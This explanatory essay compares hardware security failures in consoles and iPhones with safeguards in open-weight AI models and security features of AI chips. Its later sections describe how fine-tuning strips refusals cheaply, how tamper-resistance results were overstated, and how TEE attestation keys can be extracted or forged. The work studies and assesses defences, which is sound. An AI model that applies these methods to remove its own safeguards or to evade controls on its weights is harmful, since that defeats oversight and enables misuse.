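| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | Computer, cable and a piece of foil; no need to open the console | Yes, from 2018, but modchips can still attack the newer consoles |
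| iPhones with an A11 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.0 | Computer and cable; no need to open the phone | Yes, in the A12 |
| iPhones with an A12 | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | Microcontroller board, computer and cable; no need to open the phone | Apparently, in the A14 |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Microcontroller, a few parts, opening the console and soldering | Apparently, with voltage detectors by the end of 2014 |

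The "Years" column is not a ranking of the designs, because it relies on the dates when flaws became public, and someone may have found them earlier. The checkm8 bug gives the A11 only two years, far fewer than the A12, but the bug had been in iPhones since the 4S in 2011 and went almost seven years without a known discovery. axi0mX had found it by the summer of 2018, less than a year after the A11 came out. Magnet's lawsuit alleges that the company had researched the A12 flaw in secret before it became public.

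Attackers' motivation also matters. The Xbox One's official developer mode let people run their own programs, which removed one of the main reasons to hack it. Michael Steil had made a similar argument about Linux on the PlayStation 3. Tom's Hardware points out that most Xbox One games are also available on PCs, often in better quality. The Switch, by contrast, had popular games that Nintendo sold only for its own console, and it had no official way to run homebrew.

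Gaasedelen began working on the Xbox One in early 2024, more than ten years after its release, and had never carried out a voltage glitch before. He made extensive use of AI, which earlier hackers didn't have, to write emulators of the boot ROM and the hardware around it. Neither the 12 years the console withstood attacks nor his roughly two years of work is quite a fair measure of its security, because we don't know how many others tried and gave up. Someone did read the boot ROM under an electron microscope, which suggests there was some interest. Still, a boot ROM with no known bugs, which needed two precisely timed faults, was clearly much harder to break than one that copied too much data over USB.

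### Cables and soldering irons

The number of people who can use an exploit depends mostly on the equipment and work it requires per device. An early Switch owner could try the cable exploit immediately and restart the console if it failed. Bliss requires soldering, as the later Switch modchips do, which will put off many Xbox One owners.

A cable-only exploit also helps people who cannot modify the device permanently. A police laboratory can connect a seized iPhone to a computer and later return it looking untouched, but it would be much more reluctant to solder wires to evidence. The PlayStation 3 keys spread most easily because they are numbers that anyone can copy.

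A designer who can't rule out every attack can still do a lot of good by making sure the remaining ones require opening the device. Defences against voltage faults won't help much if the boot ROM still has a bug that anyone can exploit with a cable.

### What should designers do, and what does it cost?

**Designers can put less code in the boot ROM and keep complex USB handling out of it.** The public flaws in the Switch, the A11 and the A12 all involved USB data arriving in recovery mode. The Xbox One's boot ROM reads the next stage from storage, which is a much simpler job. But a damaged device may then be impossible to repair. According to The CyberSec Guru, an Xbox One with corrupted storage was effectively scrap until Bliss offered a way to restore it. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping spare copies of the next stage and putting USB recovery there, where an update can fix any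 flaws. This doesn't help if the whole storage chip fails.

**Hardware can turn on memory protection before the first instruction runs.** On the Xbox One, software had to turn the protection on, so Gaasedelen could use a fault to keep it off. If the hardware starts with strict rules already active, skipping an instruction leaves them in place. Apple's A12 had a related problem. It had a unit that could have blocked the USB controller's stray writes, but the boot ROM left that unit in bypass mode. Starting with protection on mainly adds design and testing work, because the first rules are as permanent as the boot ROM and a mistake in them could stop every chip from starting.

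**Giving each device its own keys** limits the damage from an extracted secret to that device. The iPhone has this protection, but the Switch's TSEC keys don't. Vendors can't make every key unique, because all consoles must read the same game discs and so need some shared secret. The Xbox One's designers made its global key available only to the boot ROM, which was a sensible compromise, but Bliss attacks the boot ROM. Separate keys also add work at the factory, and the vendor must either encrypt software for each device or have the device encrypt it again after installation.

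If the second boot stage is replaceable and the device blocks old versions, the vendor can fix nearly everything except the boot ROM. The device needs fuses or another secure record of which versions are too old, and the vendor has to maintain signing keys and updates for years. These measures don't protect a device once someone controls the boot ROM, but mike_hearn points out that Microsoft's servers can still recognise a 2013 console. Microsoft could restrict all such consoles online, but this would also affect the many owners who have never modified theirs.

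**Designers can add defences against faults.** Random pauses have little downside, because the boot ROM runs so briefly that nobody notices them. Voltage detectors are riskier. If they are too sensitive, they will restart healthy consoles whenever the power fluctuates, which may be why Microsoft did not use them from the start. Another option is lockstep, which takes up more space on the chip. Two processor cores run the same instructions, and the chip stops if their results differ. A commenter replying to mike_hearn suggested running the second core slightly behind the first, so that a single voltage drop would hit them at different points in the program. Another asked whether an attacker could glitch both cores. An attacker probably could in principle, but would have to cause matching errors, which should be much harder.

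**Outsiders can review the design before manufacturing.** Semiconductor Engineering concludes from Bliss that companies should test their chips against fault injection rather than assume a careful design will resist it. Outside reviewers would also catch ordinary bugs. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues found the Switch flaw quickly, so someone would probably have caught it earlier if NVIDIA had shown the code to more people. But a review takes time, and any problem found after manufacturing will be in every chip already made.

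### Designs that anyone can read

Two projects take outside review further by publishing their designs. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a complete security chip with an open-source hardware design and boot ROM code. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a smaller root of trust that companies can build into larger chips, such as server processors.

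OpenTitan and Caliptra both follow much of the advice above. OpenTitan's main design runs two cores in lockstep, enforces memory protection rules from reset, and passes control from the boot ROM to a signed second stage that updates can replace. Caliptra derives each chip's identity from a secret unique to that chip. Its original design receives its first firmware from the rest of the chip through a simple mailbox, so its boot ROM doesn't need USB code. The rest of the chip still has to obtain that firmware, and bugs there can stop the device from starting even if Caliptra rejects forged firmware.

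Publishing boot ROM code helps attackers as well as reviewers. It still seems worthwhile, because hackers eventually read the boot ROMs of the Switch, the iPhone and the Xbox One anyway. Secrecy delayed them for some time, but it also let few friendly reviewers look for bugs while the chips could still be changed.

Publishing the code and chip design doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read the code, or that the finished chip will match the design. Open designs also haven't been tested as a popular console is, by millions of owners with years to experiment and a good reason to do so. It's too early to say that they would last longer than the Xbox One.

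### Have the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 fallen?

The PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys may have leaked. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* says that someone published "validated" keys on 31 December 2025. Law (2026), in *Hackers Have Allegedly Leaked Sony PS5 ROM Keys*, treats this only as a claim, and Spilled's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked online* discusses what would follow if the keys were authentic. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* says the console has "essentially been cracked", but it relies partly on The CyberSec Guru, so the two reports are not independent.

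That headline goes too far, even if the keys are real. The reported keys would decrypt the boot loader, making it easier to look for bugs, but would not let anyone sign a modified version. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* also reports that the leak does not allow an immediate jailbreak. Sony can't change the keys in consoles it has already sold, so the leak could become more serious if someone finds a suitable bug later.

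The Switch 2 seems more secure. On its launch day in June 2025, the developer David Buchanan made it display his own graphic, but Racinowska, in *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*, reports that his exploit did not reach the kernel. In May 2026, developers quoted in Sabi's (2026) *Nintendo Switch 2 Hack Still Years Away* said that a meaningful hack would probably take years. In July, another developer showed an exploit that works without an internet connection. Noorali (2026), in *Switch 2*, reports that this exploit cannot run modified firmware or pirated games, and Digital Citizen, in *Nintendo Switch 2 Gets a New Offline Userland Exploit*, expects that Nintendo could patch it.

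According to the same Hacker News discussion, the Switch 2 uses lockstep in both its boot processor and its security processor. This should make voltage fault attacks harder, though it does nothing against cartridges like the MIG Flash. The Switch 2 had been on sale for just over 13 months at the time of the July exploit, about as long as the first Switch had been when its boot ROM flaw became public.

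## What does this imply for safeguards inside released AI models?

Some AI developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computer and change it. These open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1. Many leading models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's servers.

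Once a model's weights are public, its developer is in much the same position as Nintendo after it sold the first Switches. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

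A developer can release a safer version of a model later, but this doesn't protect against people who choose to use the old one. Switch hackers similarly loaded old signed code on TSEC because it had the bugs they needed.

Once someone works out how to remove a model's safeguards, other people can use the same method on any copy of that model, and often on other models. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models to adapt them to their own data, but according to Casper and colleagues, people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

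### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers can't change a boot ROM any more than the vendor can, so the Switch and iPhone exploits are tethered, meaning they must be run again after every reboot. A released model's weights, by contrast, are a file, so someone who fine-tunes a safeguard away can save the result and permanently remove the safeguard from that copy. They don't need a bug to do this, because fine-tuning is a normal way to adapt a model.

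Once one person has modified a model and published the file, everyone else only has to download it, whereas Switch owners have to hack each console separately. This makes the loss of a safeguard more like the publication of the PlayStation 3 root key than like a boot ROM exploit. Users still need to own or rent a computer powerful enough to run the model.

The developer also has fewer ways to recover. Nintendo could fall back on TSEC, but a model has no second processor with unused keys. Nintendo and Sony could also ban modified consoles from their online services, whereas a downloaded model usually doesn't need the developer's servers. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete harmful versions, but Casper and colleagues note that these sites can struggle to identify them.

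A console's lock guards abilities the console already has, so every Switch can run a copied game once the check is bypassed. An AI model may lack the dangerous knowledge, which helps its developer. The iPhone is a better comparison, because an attacker who gets past its signature check still needs the passcode to read most of the owner's data. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions is something like adding the signature check, while a model that never learned the answers is more like the encrypted phone and has held up much better in tests than one trained to refuse.

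### Refusals are cheap to remove

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, and the model acquires most of its knowledge during this stage, called pretraining. They then fine-tune it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which changes what the model does more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

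Safeguards inside a released model are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several early results. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred training examples to undo a model's safety training. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company may weaken them by accident. Researchers also removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can monitor or withdraw such a service.

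A larger and more recent test gave much the same result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of different settings for each combination. They then sent the models harmful requests and scored the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing replies. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

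Without the condition about general ability, some tampered models looked very dangerous because they agreed to everything, but they may have been too damaged to give useful help. The test also measures willingness, not expertise, and a convincing answer can be wrong. It shows that refusals do not survive tampering, but not how much harm each model could do afterwards.

### Training a model to resist tampering

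Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built by attacking their own model during training:

1. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is a form of "unlearning", which scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text.
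2. They simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. They measure how well the attacked copy has recovered the knowledge, and adjust the original so that the same kind of attack would recover less.
4. They repeat this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

In each round, the training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

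a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to the model's other abilities)

The numbers a and b set the weights of the two terms. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term four times the weight of the second. A defender who ignored the second term could get perfect resistance by filling the model with noise, but the model would be useless.

They measured success with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are not dangerous themselves, but experts chose them because people who can answer them probably also have dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over up to 26 attacks.

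| Subject | WMDP score without TAR | With TAR | With TAR, after tampering | Other subjects without TAR | Other subjects with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

These results looked very good, because earlier methods had let the biosecurity score climb back above 60% after the same attacks. But TAR made the model get about one more question in ten wrong on other subjects, and it worked much less well for refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

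### How the results came to look better than they were

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model, running each five times with the original software and settings but different random choices. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

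The reported figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were not wrong. But the typical run doesn't matter to an attacker, who can try several times and keep the best model, much as they can keep retrying a voltage glitch.

Qi and colleagues found other ways that evaluators can overestimate such a defence. Ordinary changes to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks more reliable. They didn't need to tamper with an early version of the TAR model at all. It got more than 45% of the questions right when they used its usual chat format and read its full answers, so it still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. A second version fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

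The damage to other abilities was also greater than it first appeared. The second version's score fell from 74% to 5% on a test of school mathematics and from 55% to 21% on a programming test. Both versions were more willing than the original model to help with other kinds of harmful request. RepNoise, another defence that Qi and colleagues examined, failed in repeated runs too.

The claims for TAR have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later revision of their paper, which cites Qi and colleagues' critique, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that it resists hundreds of steps.

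Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 safe, for example, is rated only to hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. Microsoft's $600 target for the Xbox One was similarly specific.

Other defences have the same problem. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best hold for only several hundred steps when other teams test them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods, and that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

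### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

When knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data.

The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 hazard-related documents. More than 90% of the training documents are not flagged and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. One of the filtered models used a stricter version of the filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about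 8% of the main training text.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance in the harder format, where a model can't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues had taken some care over these questions, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the public version of the test right.

They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning each one for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. This took 17 hours on two powerful graphics chips. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

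O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the fake documents still exposed them to the subject.

### When the user supplies what is missing

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. In the iPhone comparison, supplying the fact is like entering the phone's passcode. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering.

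The researchers could partly prevent this with circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text. Models with both protections struggled to answer even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the text, none of the protections worked.

How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model with a search tool could look for the paper itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and that a model without the background knowledge may be at the same disadvantage as a novice. They know of nobody who has tested this on large models.

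Filtering seems to work for specialised facts, which appear in only a small part of the training data. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, because these don't require rare knowledge. Computer hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether a filter could separate what attackers need from what defenders need.

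It is also unclear whether these results carry over to the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, a much stronger model, was ineffective. They can't explain why, because developers publish little about what they filter.

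### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Withstanding ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a good result for a defence, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is "not a very large amount". Anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues think the training data may be the real obstacle. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless substitute for dangerous material. An attacker would need the dangerous material itself and the expertise to judge it, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has measured how good the material would have to be.

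That cost would deter most individuals, but only one person has to pay it. If they publish the data or the retrained model, everyone else can get it for free. A group planning an attack has no reason to publish. Hobbyists who dislike refusals do publish their models, but they have less reason to spend years collecting hazardous biology data.

For some kinds of AI misuse, a barrier also has to stop more people than it did on consoles. Nintendo could tolerate modchips as long as most owners didn't use them, because its losses depended on the number of pirates. Some AI misuse, such as fraud, is similar because the number of victims grows with the number of people committing it. But a biological attack might need only one capable group, and a barrier that stops 99% of people may not stop that group.

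### Should developers release the weights?

People worried about open release argue that developers should decide whether to release a model as if its safeguards will fail. Nobody can recall the weights after release, and somebody will probably remove the refusals, so developers should ask what the model could do without refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment has to consider malicious fine-tuning. It adds that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards.

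This has already happened with images. People run modified open-weight image models at home, using files that nobody can withdraw, and according to Casper and colleagues these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Supporters of open release can argue that its benefits are large and the added danger is small, even if the safeguards can be broken. Researchers can study open models in ways that closed ones don't allow. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1, for example, let outsiders do safety research close to the frontier. Open models also lower costs and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. In 2024, when models were much weaker than today's, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the ability to monitor them and act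 later.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. These positions fit the companies' business interests fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and NVIDIA sells chips that run both open and closed models. OpenAI has also released the open-weight gpt-oss models, so a company can take different positions for different models.

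One way to decide whether to release a model is to estimate its "marginal risk", or how much it would add to the danger from models and other technologies that people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this approach and its main weakness. Each release may add only a little risk, but the increases can add up, and a developer can always cite the previous model to argue that the next one adds no danger.

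Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If one developer keeps its weights closed, another will probably publish a similar model within a year or so. The delay could still be useful if governments and companies spend it preparing, for example by fixing the software flaws that a stronger model would find.

CFG's policy report *Beyond the binary* argues against treating model release as a choice between fully open and fully closed. It recommends that developers who release weights invest in safeguards designed for open release, though it notes that these are at an early stage. Developers can also release in stages, first offering a model through their own servers or to a small group of testers, so they can watch how people use it while they can still change it.

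No public test has found refusals that reliably survive tampering, so the evidence supports the cautious side on how to judge a model. That isn't a reason to keep every model closed, because many would do little harm even without safeguards, and releasing them has benefits. Filtering can make more models safe to release because it reduces what an attacker finds after removing the refusals. So far there is good evidence for filtering only in small models and only for specialised knowledge such as biology, so developers can't yet rely on it for a model whose main danger is skill at hacking.

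Developers could settle part of the dispute for each model by attacking it themselves before release, but few seem to do so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were running rigorous safety tests, and Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Even if careful testers fail to break a model's safeguards, other people may still succeed, because they will have much longer to try. The attack on the Xbox One came more than a decade after its launch, and people may keep copies of a downloaded model for just as long.

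## What does it imply for AI chips that guard models or enforce rules?

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed often runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The weights are then in hardware that somebody else holds, just as Nintendo's keys are in consoles that players have at home. The console cases apply directly to AI chips because these chips also start from boot ROMs and keys in fuses. Caliptra, the open root of trust, is meant for chips like these.

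Companies and governments want AI chips to protect models and enforce export controls. Confidential computing protects a model by keeping it encrypted and proving to its developer what software is running. For export control, US lawmakers want advanced chips to include a way to verify that they have not gone to China, and some policymakers would let vendors switch chips off remotely.

### Running a model on someone else's machine

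Confidential computing takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), with a TEE the cloud company runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

Intel's version for servers is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has, and detects tampering with that memory. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation when an AI model runs, by encrypting the connections between the processor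 and the GPUs.

A developer can then release a model's weights to a distant machine roughly as follows:

1. As the machine starts, its processor and GPU record hashes of the software they load.
2. The developer sends a random challenge, so the cloud company can't answer with an old report.
3. Each chip signs its hashes and the challenge with a private attestation key.
4. The developer checks both signatures, the manufacturers' certificates for the keys, and the hashes.
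5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The developer's server makes the decision here, not a boot ROM, so the developer can change the rules whenever it likes.

### When is a leaked attestation key permanent?

The PlayStation 3 checked signatures that Sony had made, whereas in attestation the chip signs with its own private key and an outsider checks the signature.

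Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can use any computer to sign a false report. The report can describe approved software that isn't running, and the signature will still be genuine. If the key comes from a secret in the chip's fuses, no update can replace that secret, so the failure is as permanent as Sony's, but it affects only that chip.

A leaked key doesn't have to compromise other chips, though. If every chip has its own key, the verifier can add the leaked one to a list of keys it rejects. That takes one change on a server, much like Nintendo's ban on a single console's certificate. The chip still works, but the verifier no longer trusts its reports.

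Revocation only works if the verifier finds out about the leak, and an attacker who wants to steal models has no reason to publish the key. It also can't recover weights the developer has already released. And if many chips share a key, or if the manufacturer's certificate-signing key leaks, the verifier has to reject all the uncompromised chips too.

An attack on AMD's "Milan" server processors falls somewhere in between. These chips calculate their attestation key from a secret seed and the version numbers of their firmware, so an update produces a new key, and an attacker who has only the old key can't pose as an updated machine. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed using only software. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's security processor, then exploited a flaw in the controller that guards the fuses.

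With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version and make an outdated processor appear up to date. Each seed belongs to one chip, so AMD can still revoke the chips it knows are compromised. But a verifier can't tell which other Milan owners have extracted their seeds, so a cautious verifier may have to stop trusting the whole Milan generation.

### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

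In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the protected memory of server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so an interposer captures only ciphertext. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker who watches long enough can work out which ciphertext stands for which value and read secrets without learning the key. Sony made a similar mistake when it kept a value constant that should have changed each time.

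WireTap and TEE.fail work this way. Battering RAM instead maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, which lets an attacker reach protected data through the wrong address. The Intel processors in the table come from Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025).

| Attack | Memory | Intel processors affected | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd Gen Xeon | Records encrypted traffic |
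| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd Gen Xeon | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon, Xeon 6 | Records encrypted traffic |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on newer servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000 and uses parts anyone can buy. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature turned on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that an attacker can obtain the entire provisioning certification key on TDX, which vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports.

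This also undermines NVIDIA's protection, even though the GPU has no slot for an interposer because its memory is in the same package as the chip. A developer checks a report from the processor and another from the GPU. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the first and use a real GPU for the second. The developer then sends the weights' decryption key to a machine whose processor provides no protection, and the attacker can read the weights before they reach the GPU.

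Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD also considered them out of scope and did not plan any mitigations. NVIDIA's customers depend on these decisions, because the GPU's report is of little use without a trustworthy processor beside it.

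Excluding physical attacks is understandable, because an attacker has to open a server and install a device, and large data centres have guards and cameras. But those guards work for the cloud company, which confidential computing is supposed to keep out. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as protection even from someone who can change any software on the machine. With physical attacks excluded, it protects against little else. It still stops remote hackers and employees who can't get into the server room, but not an operator who is willing to open the case. Microsoft made the opposite choice for the Xbox One, whose design treated even the console's own working memory as untrusted.

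A proper fix would need a new memory encryption engine inside the processor. Intel once sold PC chips that resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption with every write, but it discontinued the feature, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware is "not realistic as of 2026" and proposes having an organisation vouch for its machines instead. That may help, but it brings back some of the trust in people that the hardware was supposed to replace.

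### How can a chip prove where it is?

A trusted server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing the chip's signed reply to a challenge. This is better than relying on the chip to report its position, because its holder could feed it a false one. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, that time covers a round trip, so the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away.

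A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip isn't in mainland China. The holder can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Signals often travel by indirect routes, and network equipment adds delay, so the vendor needs trusted servers fairly near the places where chips are supposed to be.

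All this depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times will be consistent with the chip being in Singapore.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs, already does part of this job. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a version that Reuters described in December 2025 could use communication delays to estimate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA says the program also checks each GPU's identity and firmware every day, using reports that the chip signs.

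Those signed checks work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper chips can be monitored but don't support the checks, and still older chips support neither. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit, traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102 GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. None of those GPUs supports the signed checks.

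### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA accepts location checks much more readily than remote disabling. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered in August, the company called a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the mere existence of the back door also made people distrust the technology. NVIDIA says optional software such as "find my phone" is different because the user controls it.

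NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, but the console cases support part of its argument. A kill switch would put a powerful function behind a key or code that might be impossible to replace, which would make it an attractive target, like TSEC on the Switch. A location report is less dangerous because a chip can sign one without giving anybody the power to turn the chip off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects even to built-in location checks, arguing that they would create new vulnerabilities. Any added code can have bugs, but code that only signs a reply can be small, and the vendor can keep most of it outside the boot ROM.

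In November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence for tracking. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that customers could then "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

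The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for NVIDIA's new monitoring software. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress about how its chips had reached China. NVIDIA still objects to kill switches. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can't disable a GPU or change how it works.

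Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" that NVIDIA says it runs in its own cloud service. Jacobs thought the original version was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement partly fixes this, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

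### What will the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming US law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Its requirements have become more flexible since Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in 2025. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every chip the bill covered.

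The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed on-site audits, inventories and regular certification by a US company, as well as timed replies to a trusted server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026.

Press reports disagreed about what the committee approved. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* wrote that the bill mandated location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* wrote that it did not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing business practices could count toward compliance. Both could be right if companies must verify where their chips are but can choose how. A House Rules Committee document from June 2026 contains another version, from Huizenga, that starts with a government study of possible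 methods.

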